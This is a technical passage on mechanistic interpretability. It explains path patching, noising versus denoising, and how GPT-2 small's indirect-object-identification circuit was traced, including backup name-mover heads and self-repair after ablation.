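Suppose *p* in the linear toy network is an MLP instead of a head. In run 3, *p* responds to the change in *h* and falls to 0, so *r* would also output 0. The score in run 4 is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, so path patching from *h* to *r* gives a drop of 3 instead of 2. The drop from *h* to the output also rises to 3, for the same reason. The two direct effects now account for all 6 points, and the results no longer show *p* as a separate step.

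Recomputing the MLPs keeps the graph small because its only nodes are heads. But an arrow between two heads can then include MLP computation that the graph doesn't show. If an MLP between the two heads turns "this name occurred before" into "avoid this name", path patching still measures a direct effect of the first head on the second.

Freezing the MLPs as well gives a stricter test, which *How To Do Patching Fast* calls edge patching and Nanda calls direct path patching. The sender can then affect the receiver only through the residual stream, and each MLP counts as a possible sender or receiver. The same pair of heads can have different direct effects depending on whether the MLPs are frozen, so a paper that reports a "direct effect" should say whether it froze them.

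### Which prompt to use as the base

The IOI study's path patching uses noising, so a large drop shows that the path is necessary for the model's normal performance, given that everything else is working. To test whether a path is sufficient, a researcher uses denoising by swapping the two prompts in the pseudocode and checking whether restoring the path recovers the right answer.

Noising and denoising produce opposite errors in the toy network. The total effect is 4 in both directions, but under denoising the separate effects of the routes add up to 3 when *r* needs both inputs and 5 when it needs only one. Under noising, these sums are reversed.

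A denoising test can also succeed by restoring only a cross-section of the circuit, whereas noising finds the whole circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imagined model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Denoising needs to restore only two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron. The connection from the head to the neuron then carries the right information without being restored separately. In a noising test, the researcher can corrupt everything except these three connections without breaking the behaviour.

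The direction of patching makes a large difference on the IOI task. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used activation patching on 1,000 IOI prompts and their ABC counterparts in GPT-2 small. Restoring head 9.9 in an ABC run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.575, the most of any head. Corrupting it in an IOI run (noising) lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which placed it 12th. By contrast, the nine heads that detect the repeated name (previous token, duplicate token and induction heads) all ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one did under denoising.

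The second result makes sense because an ABC prompt doesn't contain "Mary", so restoring a signal about which name to avoid can't make a name mover copy it. If Wang and colleagues had used denoising with ABC prompts, they would probably have missed the early half of the circuit. Noising and denoising agree much more on pairs that only swap the two names, where the correlation between their rankings was 0.919, compared with 0.509 for ABC pairs. But both prompts in a swapped pair repeat a name, so these pairs hide some of the heads that detect the repetition.

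Wang and colleagues still found head 9.9 with noising because they froze the later heads, so those heads could not respond to the change. When they patched the path from head 9.9 to the output, it had one of the three largest positive effects. A head's direct effect can therefore be much larger than its total effect if later heads offset part of the change.

Testing both sufficiency and necessity gives the most convincing evidence, when it is practical. *The Key Handoff* (2026) does this for a lookup in Nemotron-H, a language model that combines attention with other kinds of layers. An upstream change affected the output of all 32 heads in one attention layer. Passing on only the changes in eight selected heads nearly reproduced the upstream change's effect, and freezing those eight sharply reduced it. The other 24 heads together transmitted only about 0.2 logits.

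### How many runs it takes

Runs 1 and 2 are the same for every sender, so each sender adds only runs 3 and 4. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small against one receiver takes at most 2 + 2 × 144 = 290 runs for each pair of prompts. In practice the number is lower, because only heads in earlier layers can affect the receiver.

Testing every connection takes much more computation. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. Treating the receiver's queries, keys and values separately makes 28,512 paths. All of a sender's receivers can share one run 3, because the frozen heads don't influence each other, but each path still needs its own run 4. For 200 pairs of prompts, that is about 5.7 million runs, even without testing positions separately. Wang and colleagues avoided most of these runs by starting at the output and testing only the receivers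 that earlier experiments had identified.

Edge patching takes less compute because it freezes the MLPs. The receiver's input then changes by exactly as much as the sender's output, so the researcher can skip run 3 and add new[*h*] − orig[*h*] directly to the receiver's input. *How To Do Patching Fast* describes a way to do this for any set of connections in a single run. The shortcut fails under the IOI study's definition of "direct", because the MLPs also respond to the patch, and subtracting the sender's two outputs doesn't capture their response.

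Nanda's attribution patching replaces the experiments with an estimate from gradients:

effect ≈ (new[*h*] − orig[*h*]) · (gradient of the logit difference with respect to *r*'s input)

Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to estimate the effect of every path. On IOI, the largest estimates included some of the circuit's main connections. But the estimate is poor where the model is far from linear. In the example of the name mover with a weight of 0.99 on "Mary", removing both contributions lowers the weight by 0.35, while the gradient estimate is a drop of only 0.04. Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, which a researcher can then check with real patching.

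More accurate gradient methods save much less computation. One averages the gradient over several steps between a head's original and new outputs. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) calculates that with 10 steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, this takes 10,240 backward runs per prompt. Moving all the heads together takes only 10, but the scores mix each head's own effect with its interactions with the other heads.

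In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) instead use pruning, which removes unimportant parts of a model, to discard an average of 56% of the heads before running path patching on the rest. Across four models and five tasks, this cut the computation by about 60% to 93%. It also missed some heads. For IOI in GPT-2 small, ordinary path patching found 21 heads that restored 97% of the logit difference, while the faster method found 19 that restored 82%.

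Automating the search also requires a rule for which heads to include. Andersen and colleagues include a head if the size of its effect exceeds the size of the average effect by a set number of standard deviations, between 1 and 2.5. The rule is stricter for senders in early layers, and it selects no senders for a receiver if none of the effects reaches a minimum size. Andersen and colleagues tried several settings and kept the smallest circuit that restored at least 75% of the logit difference, so the circuit's size partly reflects that target.

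### Common mistakes and how to spot them

The linear toy network is a useful test for new code because different mistakes give different answers. Path patching from *h* to *r* should lower the score by 2.

- A drop of 3 means that *p* wasn't frozen in run 3. In a real model, the sign of this mistake is that early heads seem to have strong direct effects on everything.
- A drop of 6 means that the code is doing activation patching. Some papers use the name "path patching" for this. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025), for example, defines it as replacing a head's output and measuring the change in the model's output, with no receiver and no frozen heads.
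- A drop of exactly 0 for every sender usually means that the code saved the receiver's input after restoring its original value.

Two further checks work on any model. The effect should be 0, apart from rounding, when the same prompt is used as both original and new, and when the sender is in the same layer as the receiver or a later one. A nonzero result suggests that an earlier intervention is still active.

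Misaligned tokens are harder to notice because the code runs without errors. Suppose the first name in the new prompt takes two tokens instead of one. Everything after it moves one place to the right, so position 10 holds a comma instead of the second "John", and position 14 holds "drink" instead of "to". The patch then inserts activations from a different kind of token. Typical signs are large effects from heads that have nothing to do with names and results that change sharply when the researcher leaves out a few names or one template. Printing the two prompts token by token is the simplest check. The IOI dataset's one-token words prevent the problem.

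An average over prompts can hide effects with opposite signs. Suppose a head always favours the first name in the prompt. It adds 1 to the logit difference on ABBA prompts, where the first name is the right answer, and subtracts 1 on BABA prompts. If the dataset has equal numbers of both, the average effect of patching this head is 0, although the head changes the logit difference on every prompt.

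Sometimes this cancellation is what the researcher wants. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), which extended the method to arbitrary sets of paths, gives the example of asking which of two animals is bigger. Parts of the model that make common words more likely also affect the answer. Adding the same questions with "smaller" in place of "bigger" cancels their contribution and leaves that of the parts that store facts about animals. But cancellation can also make an incomplete explanation look accurate if its errors raise the score on some prompts and lower it on others. Reporting the mean absolute effect alongside the ordinary mean shows whether this is happening, and splitting the results by name order shows where.

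A small sample can also cause false positives. If the effect of a path varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the average over 200 pairs has a standard error of 0.07, or 2% of GPT-2 small's normal logit difference. With 144 senders, a few heads that have no real effect will show one larger than twice the standard error by chance.

Dividing effects by the gap between the original and new scores makes them easier to compare across tasks, but is only safe when the gap is large. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies path patching to a model that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in colliders. The average logit difference was 0.021 on the original inputs and 0.089 on the corrupted ones, so the gap was −0.068. Dividing by this number reverses the sign of every effect and makes it about 15 times as large. A change of 0.01,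 which could easily be noise, becomes −0.15. Publishing the raw changes next to the normalised ones lets readers see this problem.

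## Tracing the circuit backwards from the output

Path patching tests one set of receivers at a time, so Wang and colleagues had to choose which receivers to test and in what order. They started at the output, because whatever the model does to solve the task must eventually show up there. The heads that affected the output directly became the next receivers, and the search continued in this way back to the early layers. It accounts for 18 of the circuit's 26 heads:

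| Receiver | Position of the senders | Heads found | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | END | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name movers |
| Output | END | 10.7, 11.10 | Negative name movers |
| Queries of the name movers | END | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition heads |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | S2 | 0.1, 3.0 | Duplicate token heads |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | S2 | 5.5, 6.9 | Induction heads |
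| Keys of the S-inhibition heads | S2 | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 | "Fuzzy" duplicate token and induction heads |
| Keys of the induction heads | Word after S1 | 2.2, 4.11 | Previous token heads |

The other eight are the backup name movers, which the researchers found only after knocking out the regular ones.

### From the output to the name movers

Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large direct effect on the output. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, used ordinary activation patching on pairs of prompts that differ only in their names and found that the same three heads had the largest positive effects.

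A large path effect shows that a head matters but not what it does. For example, one head might copy "Mary" into the output, while another detects that "John" is repeated and lowers its score. Patching either one could reduce the logit difference by the same amount. Wang and colleagues therefore followed each path patching result with other tests.

From the END position, the three name mover heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on IO. The researchers then compared the attention each head paid to a name with how much its output increased that name's logit. Across 500 samples, the correlation was above 0.81, as expected if the heads copy whatever they attend to.

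That correlation only covers IOI prompts, so they also measured how well each head copies names in general:

1. Take the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first MLP.
2. Multiply it by the head's value and output matrices. This gives what the head would write if it put all its attention on that name.
3. Convert the result to logits, using the final layer norm and the unembedding matrix.
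4. Check whether the name is among the five highest-scoring tokens.

The copy score is the proportion of 1,000 samples that pass the check. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, the researchers reversed the sign of what the head writes and repeated the test. These heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head, so they reliably lower the logit of the name they attend to.

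*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) reaches the same classification by a different method, which uses the heads' weights. It labels all three name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them. But head 8.11, which is not in the IOI circuit, also gets a high name-copying score of 0.88. These scores describe what a head would write if it attended to a name. It takes attention patterns to show whether the head does so on IOI prompts, and path patching to show whether the output depends on it.

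### From the name movers to the S-inhibition heads

If the name movers copy whatever they attend to, the next question is why they attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Wang and colleagues patched the path from each earlier head to the name movers' queries at END. Patching the paths from four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) significantly reduced the logit difference.

These heads could be increasing attention to "Mary" or decreasing attention to "John". When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to IO. They concluded that the four heads normally suppress attention to the subject, and named them S-inhibition heads. From END, these heads attend mostly to S2, with an average weight of 0.51.

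Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, checked this link without a second prompt. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into simple parts, to split each attention score into 64 terms. Usually 20 or fewer of these terms, and often just two or three, accounted for the score. They then measured how much each earlier head wrote in the directions those terms read.

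With all 64 terms included, many heads seemed to influence the name movers, and the S-inhibition heads did not stand out. With only the important terms, head 8.6 stood out as an input to both 9.9 and 10.0, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 were also visible as inputs to 9.9.

### Separating the name from its position

The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid a particular name ("not John") or a particular place ("not the second name"). Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. In an ordinary IOI prompt they agree, so the researchers built datasets in which they don't. Starting from "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the changes work like this:

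- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" reverses the position signal but keeps the token signal.
- "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" reverses the token signal but keeps the position signal.
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" reverses both.
- Using two random names instead makes the token signal irrelevant, with the position signal either kept or reversed.

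Using ordinary activation patching, they ran the model on the original prompt and replaced the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with their outputs on a changed prompt. The table gives the resulting logit difference, still measured as "Mary" minus "John":

| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
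| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two signals contribute almost independently, and Wang and colleagues summarise the results as

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

where each signal counts as 1 if it is original and −1 if it is reversed, and a random token signal counts as 0. Position therefore has more than twice the weight of the name. Reversing the position signal alone is enough to make the model prefer "John", while reversing the token signal alone is not. With both reversed, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary".

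All six measured values are higher than the formula predicts, by 0.28 on average. An ordinary least-squares fit gives the same two coefficients plus a constant of 0.28, which the formula leaves out. Including it reduces the average error to 0.10.

The experiment doesn't show how the model represents position. When Wang and colleagues took the S-inhibition outputs from prompts with a longer opening, the logit difference barely changed (3.57 instead of 3.56), so the signal isn't the absolute position of S1. They expected it to be mostly the distance between S1 and S2.

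Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) reached a different answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, using a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They removed the features in layer 5's attention output one at a time, and three had a notable effect on the logit difference. All three seemed to respond to repeated names, depending on whether the earlier mention came before or after the word "and".

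They tested this idea without the autoencoder by patching the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2. In one test, the replacement outputs came from prompts with different names and extra text at the start and between S1 and S2, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, where 0% is the result of setting these outputs to zero. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", the model kept 43%. The distance between the two mentions therefore matters much less than which side of "and" the first one is on. All 15 IOI templates join the two names with "and", so tests on the original dataset could not have shown this.

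### From the S-inhibition heads to the early layers

The S-inhibition heads read from S2, so Wang and colleagues next looked for heads that write useful information there. Four heads had a significant effect through the S-inhibition heads' values. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from S2 to S1, the earlier mention of the same name. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the word after S1.

Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 also helped through the keys. The researchers called them fuzzy because they spread their attention over several words. Head 5.8, for example, gives the word after S1 a weight of less than 0.1. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 hurt through the keys, although they help through another input.

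Wang and colleagues tested whether the duplicate token and induction heads supply the position signal by replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs on prompts with altered positions. This caused at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position caused less than 8% of that drop. The token signal must mostly reach the S-inhibition heads another way, presumably directly from the residual stream at S2, where "John" is the current word.

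Wang and colleagues chose the last receiver based on what researchers already knew about induction heads. These heads continue repeated patterns. In a sequence such as "A B … A", they attend from the second A to B and predict that B will come next. They can find B through its key, which contains information from earlier heads that A came before it. Wang and colleagues patched paths to the induction heads' keys at the word after S1 and identified heads 2.2 and 4.11. Induction can also work through queries, but they found no significant effect when they tested the queries at S2.

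To check all these labels outside the IOI task, the researchers gave the model sequences of 100 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy of itself. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, and heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to the earlier occurrence itself.

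Tests on random tokens can misrepresent what a head does, though. Head 0.10 did not stand out in the test for duplicate token heads. In ordinary web text, it mostly attends to the current token, but if that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier mention. A test without names is unlikely to detect this.

Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.1 behaves as an induction head mainly when at least two tokens in a row match earlier text. Its average attention to the predicted token was below 0.3 with one matching token and above 0.7 with longer matches, while head 5.5 reached 0.7 with just one. Almost every match in a repeated random sequence is long, but the only match in the prompt about Mary and John is the single token "John", because the first mention follows "and" and the second follows a comma. This probably explains why 5.5 is in the circuit and 5.1 isn't.

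Wang and colleagues say they skipped some checks for lack of time. They did not confirm from the weights that the duplicate token heads detect matching tokens and copy positions. They also did not work out how induction heads, which normally help predict the next word, come to supply a position signal.

Later work supports these connections. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split all 72 of GPT-2 small's weight matrices into simple components, each of which reads one direction and writes another. A component of head 3.0 that responds to repeated names and an induction component of head 5.5 were among the strongest inputs to the values of S-inhibition head 8.6. Deleting one query component and one key component from 8.6's weights substantially reduced its attention to S2. Some details remain unclear. In 5.5, for example, Cao et al. found a component for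 "token following a name" but not for the more specific "token after John".

Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested whether these heads depend on each other by ablating each of the four S-inhibition heads together with each of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. In all 36 pairs, ablating one head reduced the effect of ablating the other, as expected if the S-inhibition heads pass on what the earlier heads detect.

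### What the search could miss

The main search used only attention heads as senders. Wang and colleagues tested the MLPs separately, and only the first MLP had much effect when knocked out alone.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports the same pattern in versions of GPT-2 small fine-tuned on IOI, and describes the first MLP as an extended embedding. On this view, the MLP helps turn each token into the form that later layers use, which also explains why the copy score uses the residual stream after the first MLP instead of the raw token embedding.

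Testing MLPs one at a time can't rule out that several of them perform a function together. Replacing the outputs of the eleven later MLPs all at once gives a logit difference of −1.1. This could mean that these MLPs transform the signals that pass between heads, for example by combining the evidence that a name is repeated. But replacing so many outputs at once could also break the heads that read from them. Path patching can't distinguish between these explanations because it recomputes the MLPs.

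Wang and colleagues also didn't trace what feeds the name movers' keys and values. Franco and Crovella traced the keys and found that heads add important features to the IO position very early in the model. The signal that head 9.9 responds to in its keys cleanly separates names from other words. Path patching with ABC prompts probably wouldn't have revealed this signal even if Wang and colleagues had tested the keys, because an ABC prompt has a name in the same place.

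The same limitation affects heads that respond to other parts of the sentence. Franco and Crovella's trace includes two very active heads that the IOI study doesn't discuss. Head 2.8 attends to the verb and feeds both 4.11 and 8.6, and head 4.3 attends to the final preposition and the word before it. An IOI prompt and its ABC counterpart have the same verb and preposition, so patching between them leaves most of this information unchanged.

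After Franco and Crovella kept only the most frequent connections, their trace contained 69% of the original circuit's heads, and 52% of the trace's heads were in that circuit. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what the two methods can detect. Their method also has gaps, since it leaves out MLPs and mostly follows heads that put more than half their attention on one word.

According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, prompts that only swap the two names would have hidden all four induction heads, dropping them out of the top 26 under ordinary activation patching. With ABC prompts, induction head 5.5 ranks second.

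Wang and colleagues had no fixed rule for how large a head's effect had to be for them to include it. For most steps they chose the heads that stood out in a plot, and for the backup heads they used a threshold of 2%, which they call arbitrary. A strict cut-off can remove heads that the model needs. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that a fast gradient-based method gives S-inhibition heads low scores and loses some of them when it keeps only a small circuit. The same method kept all four S-inhibition heads when it was run with a generous threshold and the result was then pruned. The risk is probably greater for early heads, because the search measures every effect at the output. A change to the path from head 2.2 has to pass through the induction heads, the S-inhibition heads and the name movers before it affects the output.

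Finally, a backward search finds only the components that feed the chosen receivers. Wang and colleagues traced the inputs of the name movers but not those of the negative name movers, which also depend on earlier heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that ablating 8.6 halves the negative effects of both heads, from −1.25 to −0.62 for 10.7 and from −0.83 to −0.41 for 11.10. *Copy Suppression* (2023) adds that both heads respond to what the model is already about to predict, so 11.10 suppresses a name less when 10.7 has already done so. These connections were found because all the heads involved were already in the circuit. A head that fed only the negative name movers would have had no direct path to any of the receivers that Wang and colleagues tested.

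## Checking whether other heads compensate for a knockout

Most classes of head in the circuit contain several heads that do much the same job, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They knocked out the three they had found (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) at once, replacing their outputs with ABC means. The logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4, even though these heads have the largest positive effects on the output.

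They then repeated their first path patching experiment, from every head to the output, with the name movers still knocked out. Heads that had previously helped only slightly were now the main contributors. The two negative name movers did less harm than before, and one of them, head 10.7, now had a positive effect.

### The eight backup heads

Some of the new contributors were S-inhibition heads, which already had a place in the circuit. From the rest, Wang and colleagues kept the eight heads whose effect exceeded 2% and called them backup name movers. They describe this cut-off as arbitrary and report that the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. In the intact model, the eight heads do quite different things:

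| Heads | Attend to | Write |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Mostly IO, like the name movers | The name they attend to |
| 10.2, 11.9 | IO and S1 equally | Both names |
| 11.2 | Mostly S1 | Mostly the subject's name |
| 9.7 | S2 | Unclear: the main text has it copying the name, the appendix writing "negatively" |

Two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, can't be reacting to the knockout. They run in parallel with 9.6 and 9.9, which are in the same layer, and before 10.0, so their outputs are the same with or without the knockout. They could still pass the 2% cut-off because it applied to the size of a head's effect after the knockout, not to how much that effect had grown. The MLPs and the final layer norm can also change the effect of an unchanged output.

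Vaidyanathan and colleagues also looked for compensation by comparing noising with denoising. Five of the eight heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10) had a smaller effect when corrupted in an IOI run than when restored in an ABC run, as expected if other parts of the model normally compensate for them. But this pattern did not predict which heads would respond when the name movers were ablated.

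### Two questions about the same head

Suppose the score is the sum of two heads' outputs. Head A normally outputs 3 and head B outputs 0.5, but B outputs 3 if A outputs 0.

| Experiment | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.5 | 0 |
| Patch the path from A to the output, with B frozen | 0.5 | 3 |
| Knock out A and let B respond | 3 | 0.5 |
| Knock out B | 3 | 0.5 |
| Knock out both | 0 | 3.5 |

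Path patching in the intact model measures how much of the score A supplies, which is 3. The knockout measures how much of the score the model loses without A, which is 0.5. Both measurements are correct, and they differ because B's contribution rises from 0.5 to 3 once A is gone.

A researcher using only single knockouts would conclude that A and B are equally minor, although A supplies most of the answer. A part can therefore have a small knockout effect even when the model is using it. Knocking out suspected substitutes together helps, as does repeating path patching after each knockout, which requires one more round of runs.

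Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation in GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals added together. When they removed the name movers but froze the backup heads at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backup heads' response does keep it from falling further.

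They also used the comparison to search for backup heads. They measured how much ablating each head changes the model's predictions, first in the intact model and then with the name movers removed, and ranked heads by the increase. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 58% to 67% for four standard measures taken in the intact model and 50% by chance. Some of this advantage arises because Wang and colleagues had picked the backup heads by their effects after the same knockout.

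The discovery also led Wang and colleagues to require completeness, which means that a circuit must still match the model when the same heads are knocked out of both.

### Compensation in other models

Wang and colleagues did not know whether compensation occurred outside their special case. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found it in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one layer at a time by substituting its outputs from 15 other prompts, and measured every layer's direct contribution to the model's top answer before and after the ablation.

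Ablating one attention layer often made a later one contribute more. In the main example, layer 20 partly compensated when attention layer 18 was ablated. The late MLPs normally lower the logit of the top answer, but they lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that answer was ablated. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

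In the second response, a later part stops counteracting the part that was removed, so no other part has to take over. Suppose an early part adds 1 to a logit and a later part reacts by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early part also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. At layer 23 of 32, where the size of the compensation followed the ablated layer's direct effect most closely, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs in this way.

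Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of one task. They define compensation, which they call self-repair, as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

In the two-head example, this is −0.5 − (−3) = 2.5. They tested models from several families, mostly on a million tokens each, and for each head looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in late layers had some of their effect restored, but rarely all of it. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

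Rushing and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that compensation is usually partial. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so even a heavily reduced effect should be enough to identify them. However, they warn that compensation can be complete on narrow tasks, and with a drop of 5%, compensation on IOI is nearly complete.

### What the compensating heads respond to

The negative name movers are the best understood of the heads that compensate. They suppress whichever name the model is about to predict, so they suppress "Mary" less when the name movers stop promoting it. *Copy Suppression* compares each later head's direct contribution before and after the name movers are ablated, and attributes 39% of the total increase to the negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10.

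This doesn't fully explain why head 10.7's effect turned positive. If the head merely stopped suppressing "Mary", its effect would rise only to 0. Presumably it also begins to lower the logit of "John" more than that of "Mary".

The backup heads work differently. According to the same paper, the name movers' output makes these heads attend less to the name being copied, so they attend to it more when that output is missing. Removing only the part of the output that directly raises the logit of "Mary" barely changed what most backup heads contributed, so they must mainly respond to something else that the name movers write.

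Rushing and Nanda suggest that this could be a signal that keeps later heads from copying a name once an earlier head has done so. When the researchers gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads started copying names. They also sometimes copy names in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads do on IOI prompts and may not be their role in general. The explanation doesn't extend to every kind of head, since previous token and induction heads did not seem to have substitutes.

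### The dropout hypothesis

Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads exist because of dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero at each step. A network trained this way can't rely too heavily on any one part, so it might learn backup components. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which makes the idea plausible.

But dropout isn't necessary for compensation. The Chinchilla model was trained without it, as were the Pythia models in which Rushing and Nanda found self-repair. McGrath and colleagues say their result disproves the dropout hypothesis. It does rule out dropout as a general explanation, but dropout could still have made compensation stronger in GPT-2. Consistent with this, *Copy Suppression* reports weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, though these also differ from GPT-2 in other ways. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*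 found that compensation for head 9.9 grew as GPT-2 small was fine-tuned on IOI. It also suggests dropout as a cause but doesn't test this. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with dropout and one without.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a related behaviour in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer has just written, even when nothing is ablated. They tentatively attribute the exceptions, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, to dropout. If they are right, dropout may encourage backup components but discourage this kind of cancellation.

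It also isn't clear why a model trained without dropout would learn to compensate for damage that never happens in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks part of the network, which would reward having a substitute. Or models may not learn to compensate at all, and what looks like compensation may be a side effect of how they normally work.

### How much of the compensation comes from the ablation

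Layer norm can hide the effect of a knockout even if no other head or MLP changes its output. Removing a helpful head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, and layer norm then scales what remains back up. If the correct token has a logit of 15, scaling it up by 2% adds 0.3, which offsets the loss of a head that contributed 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it helped most, the rescaling compensated for the ablation 91% of the time with resampling, 99% with a mean and 100% with zeros. They recommend either freezing the layer norm scaling factor or avoiding zero ablation.

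Layer norm probably matters less for the IOI result, which is measured as a difference between two logits. Increasing a difference of 3.56 by 2% adds only 0.07. When Gong and colleagues froze the layer norm scaling factors, the backup heads kept about 80% of their increase in importance, while the increase for other heads mostly disappeared.

The backup heads don't respond to just any large disturbance, either. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for ones matching the name movers in depth and in how much damage their removal caused. Removing the 16 best matches did not reveal the same backup heads, and the ranking did slightly worse than chance at identifying them. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for an image model, where compensation depended on what the removed block computed rather than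 on the size of the change.

A response can be specific to the name movers without being a reaction to their loss. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that compensating parts already oppose the ablated part in the intact model, and that ablation only releases this opposition. To test this on IOI, they moved the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from their normal values to their values on a prompt with the two names swapped. At the midpoint, these outputs favour neither name. A head that responds only when the name movers' signal is lost should stay flat at first and then jump, whereas one that always opposes them should change steadily.

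Head 10.7's contribution rose steadily, by about 0.44 when the name movers lost half of their signal and by about 0.89 when they lost all of it. Of the ten heads the researchers tested in layers 10 and 11, seven responded linearly, and all seven opposed the name movers. Head 11.10 responded linearly only once the researchers also controlled head 10.7, which feeds into it.

The case is much weaker for the backup heads that most resemble name movers. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response, 10.10 responded only slightly, and 9.0 is in a layer that the change can't reach. One possible reason for the weak responses is that these heads respond to a signal that a name has been copied, whichever name it is. Both prompts in a pair have a name to copy, so swapping the names would leave that signal in place. The count of seven also depends on how the reference values are chosen, since all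 ten heads passed under a second method.

In the same experiment, replacing head 9.6 or 9.9 with its mean put the head near the neutral midpoint on average, but the effect varied across pairs. The mean fell outside the range between the head's values on the two prompts in 8% of pairs for 9.9 and 40% for 9.6. On those pairs, the knockout does more than remove the head's preference for one name, and the later heads may be responding to a signal that neither prompt would produce.

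## Measuring faithfulness, and how the ablation changes the score

Knocking out a few heads shows only what the model loses without them. To test whether the circuit could do the task alone, Wang and colleagues kept its 26 heads and knocked out all the others. The circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They call this agreement between the circuit and the full model "faithfulness". Researchers who repeated the test with seemingly minor changes got scores from 64% to well over 100% for the same circuit.

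### Where the 87% comes from

The score F(C) of a circuit C is its average logit difference on IOI prompts:

F(C) = average of (logit of IO − logit of S), with everything outside C knocked out

F(M) is the same average logit difference for the full model M, with nothing knocked out. The faithfulness gap is |F(M) − F(C)|, and a smaller gap means a more faithful circuit. For the IOI study, F(M) is 3.56 and F(C) is 3.10, so the gap is 0.46, or 13% of F(M). A logit difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one, compared with about 22 times for 3.10.

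The previous token heads stay intact only at the word after S1, the duplicate token and induction heads only at S2, and the circuit's other 17 heads only at END. On the 14-token prompt about Mary and John, the test keeps 26 head outputs and replaces the other 1,990 with ABC means. For example, it keeps head 9.9's output at END and replaces it with the head's mean at the other 13 positions.

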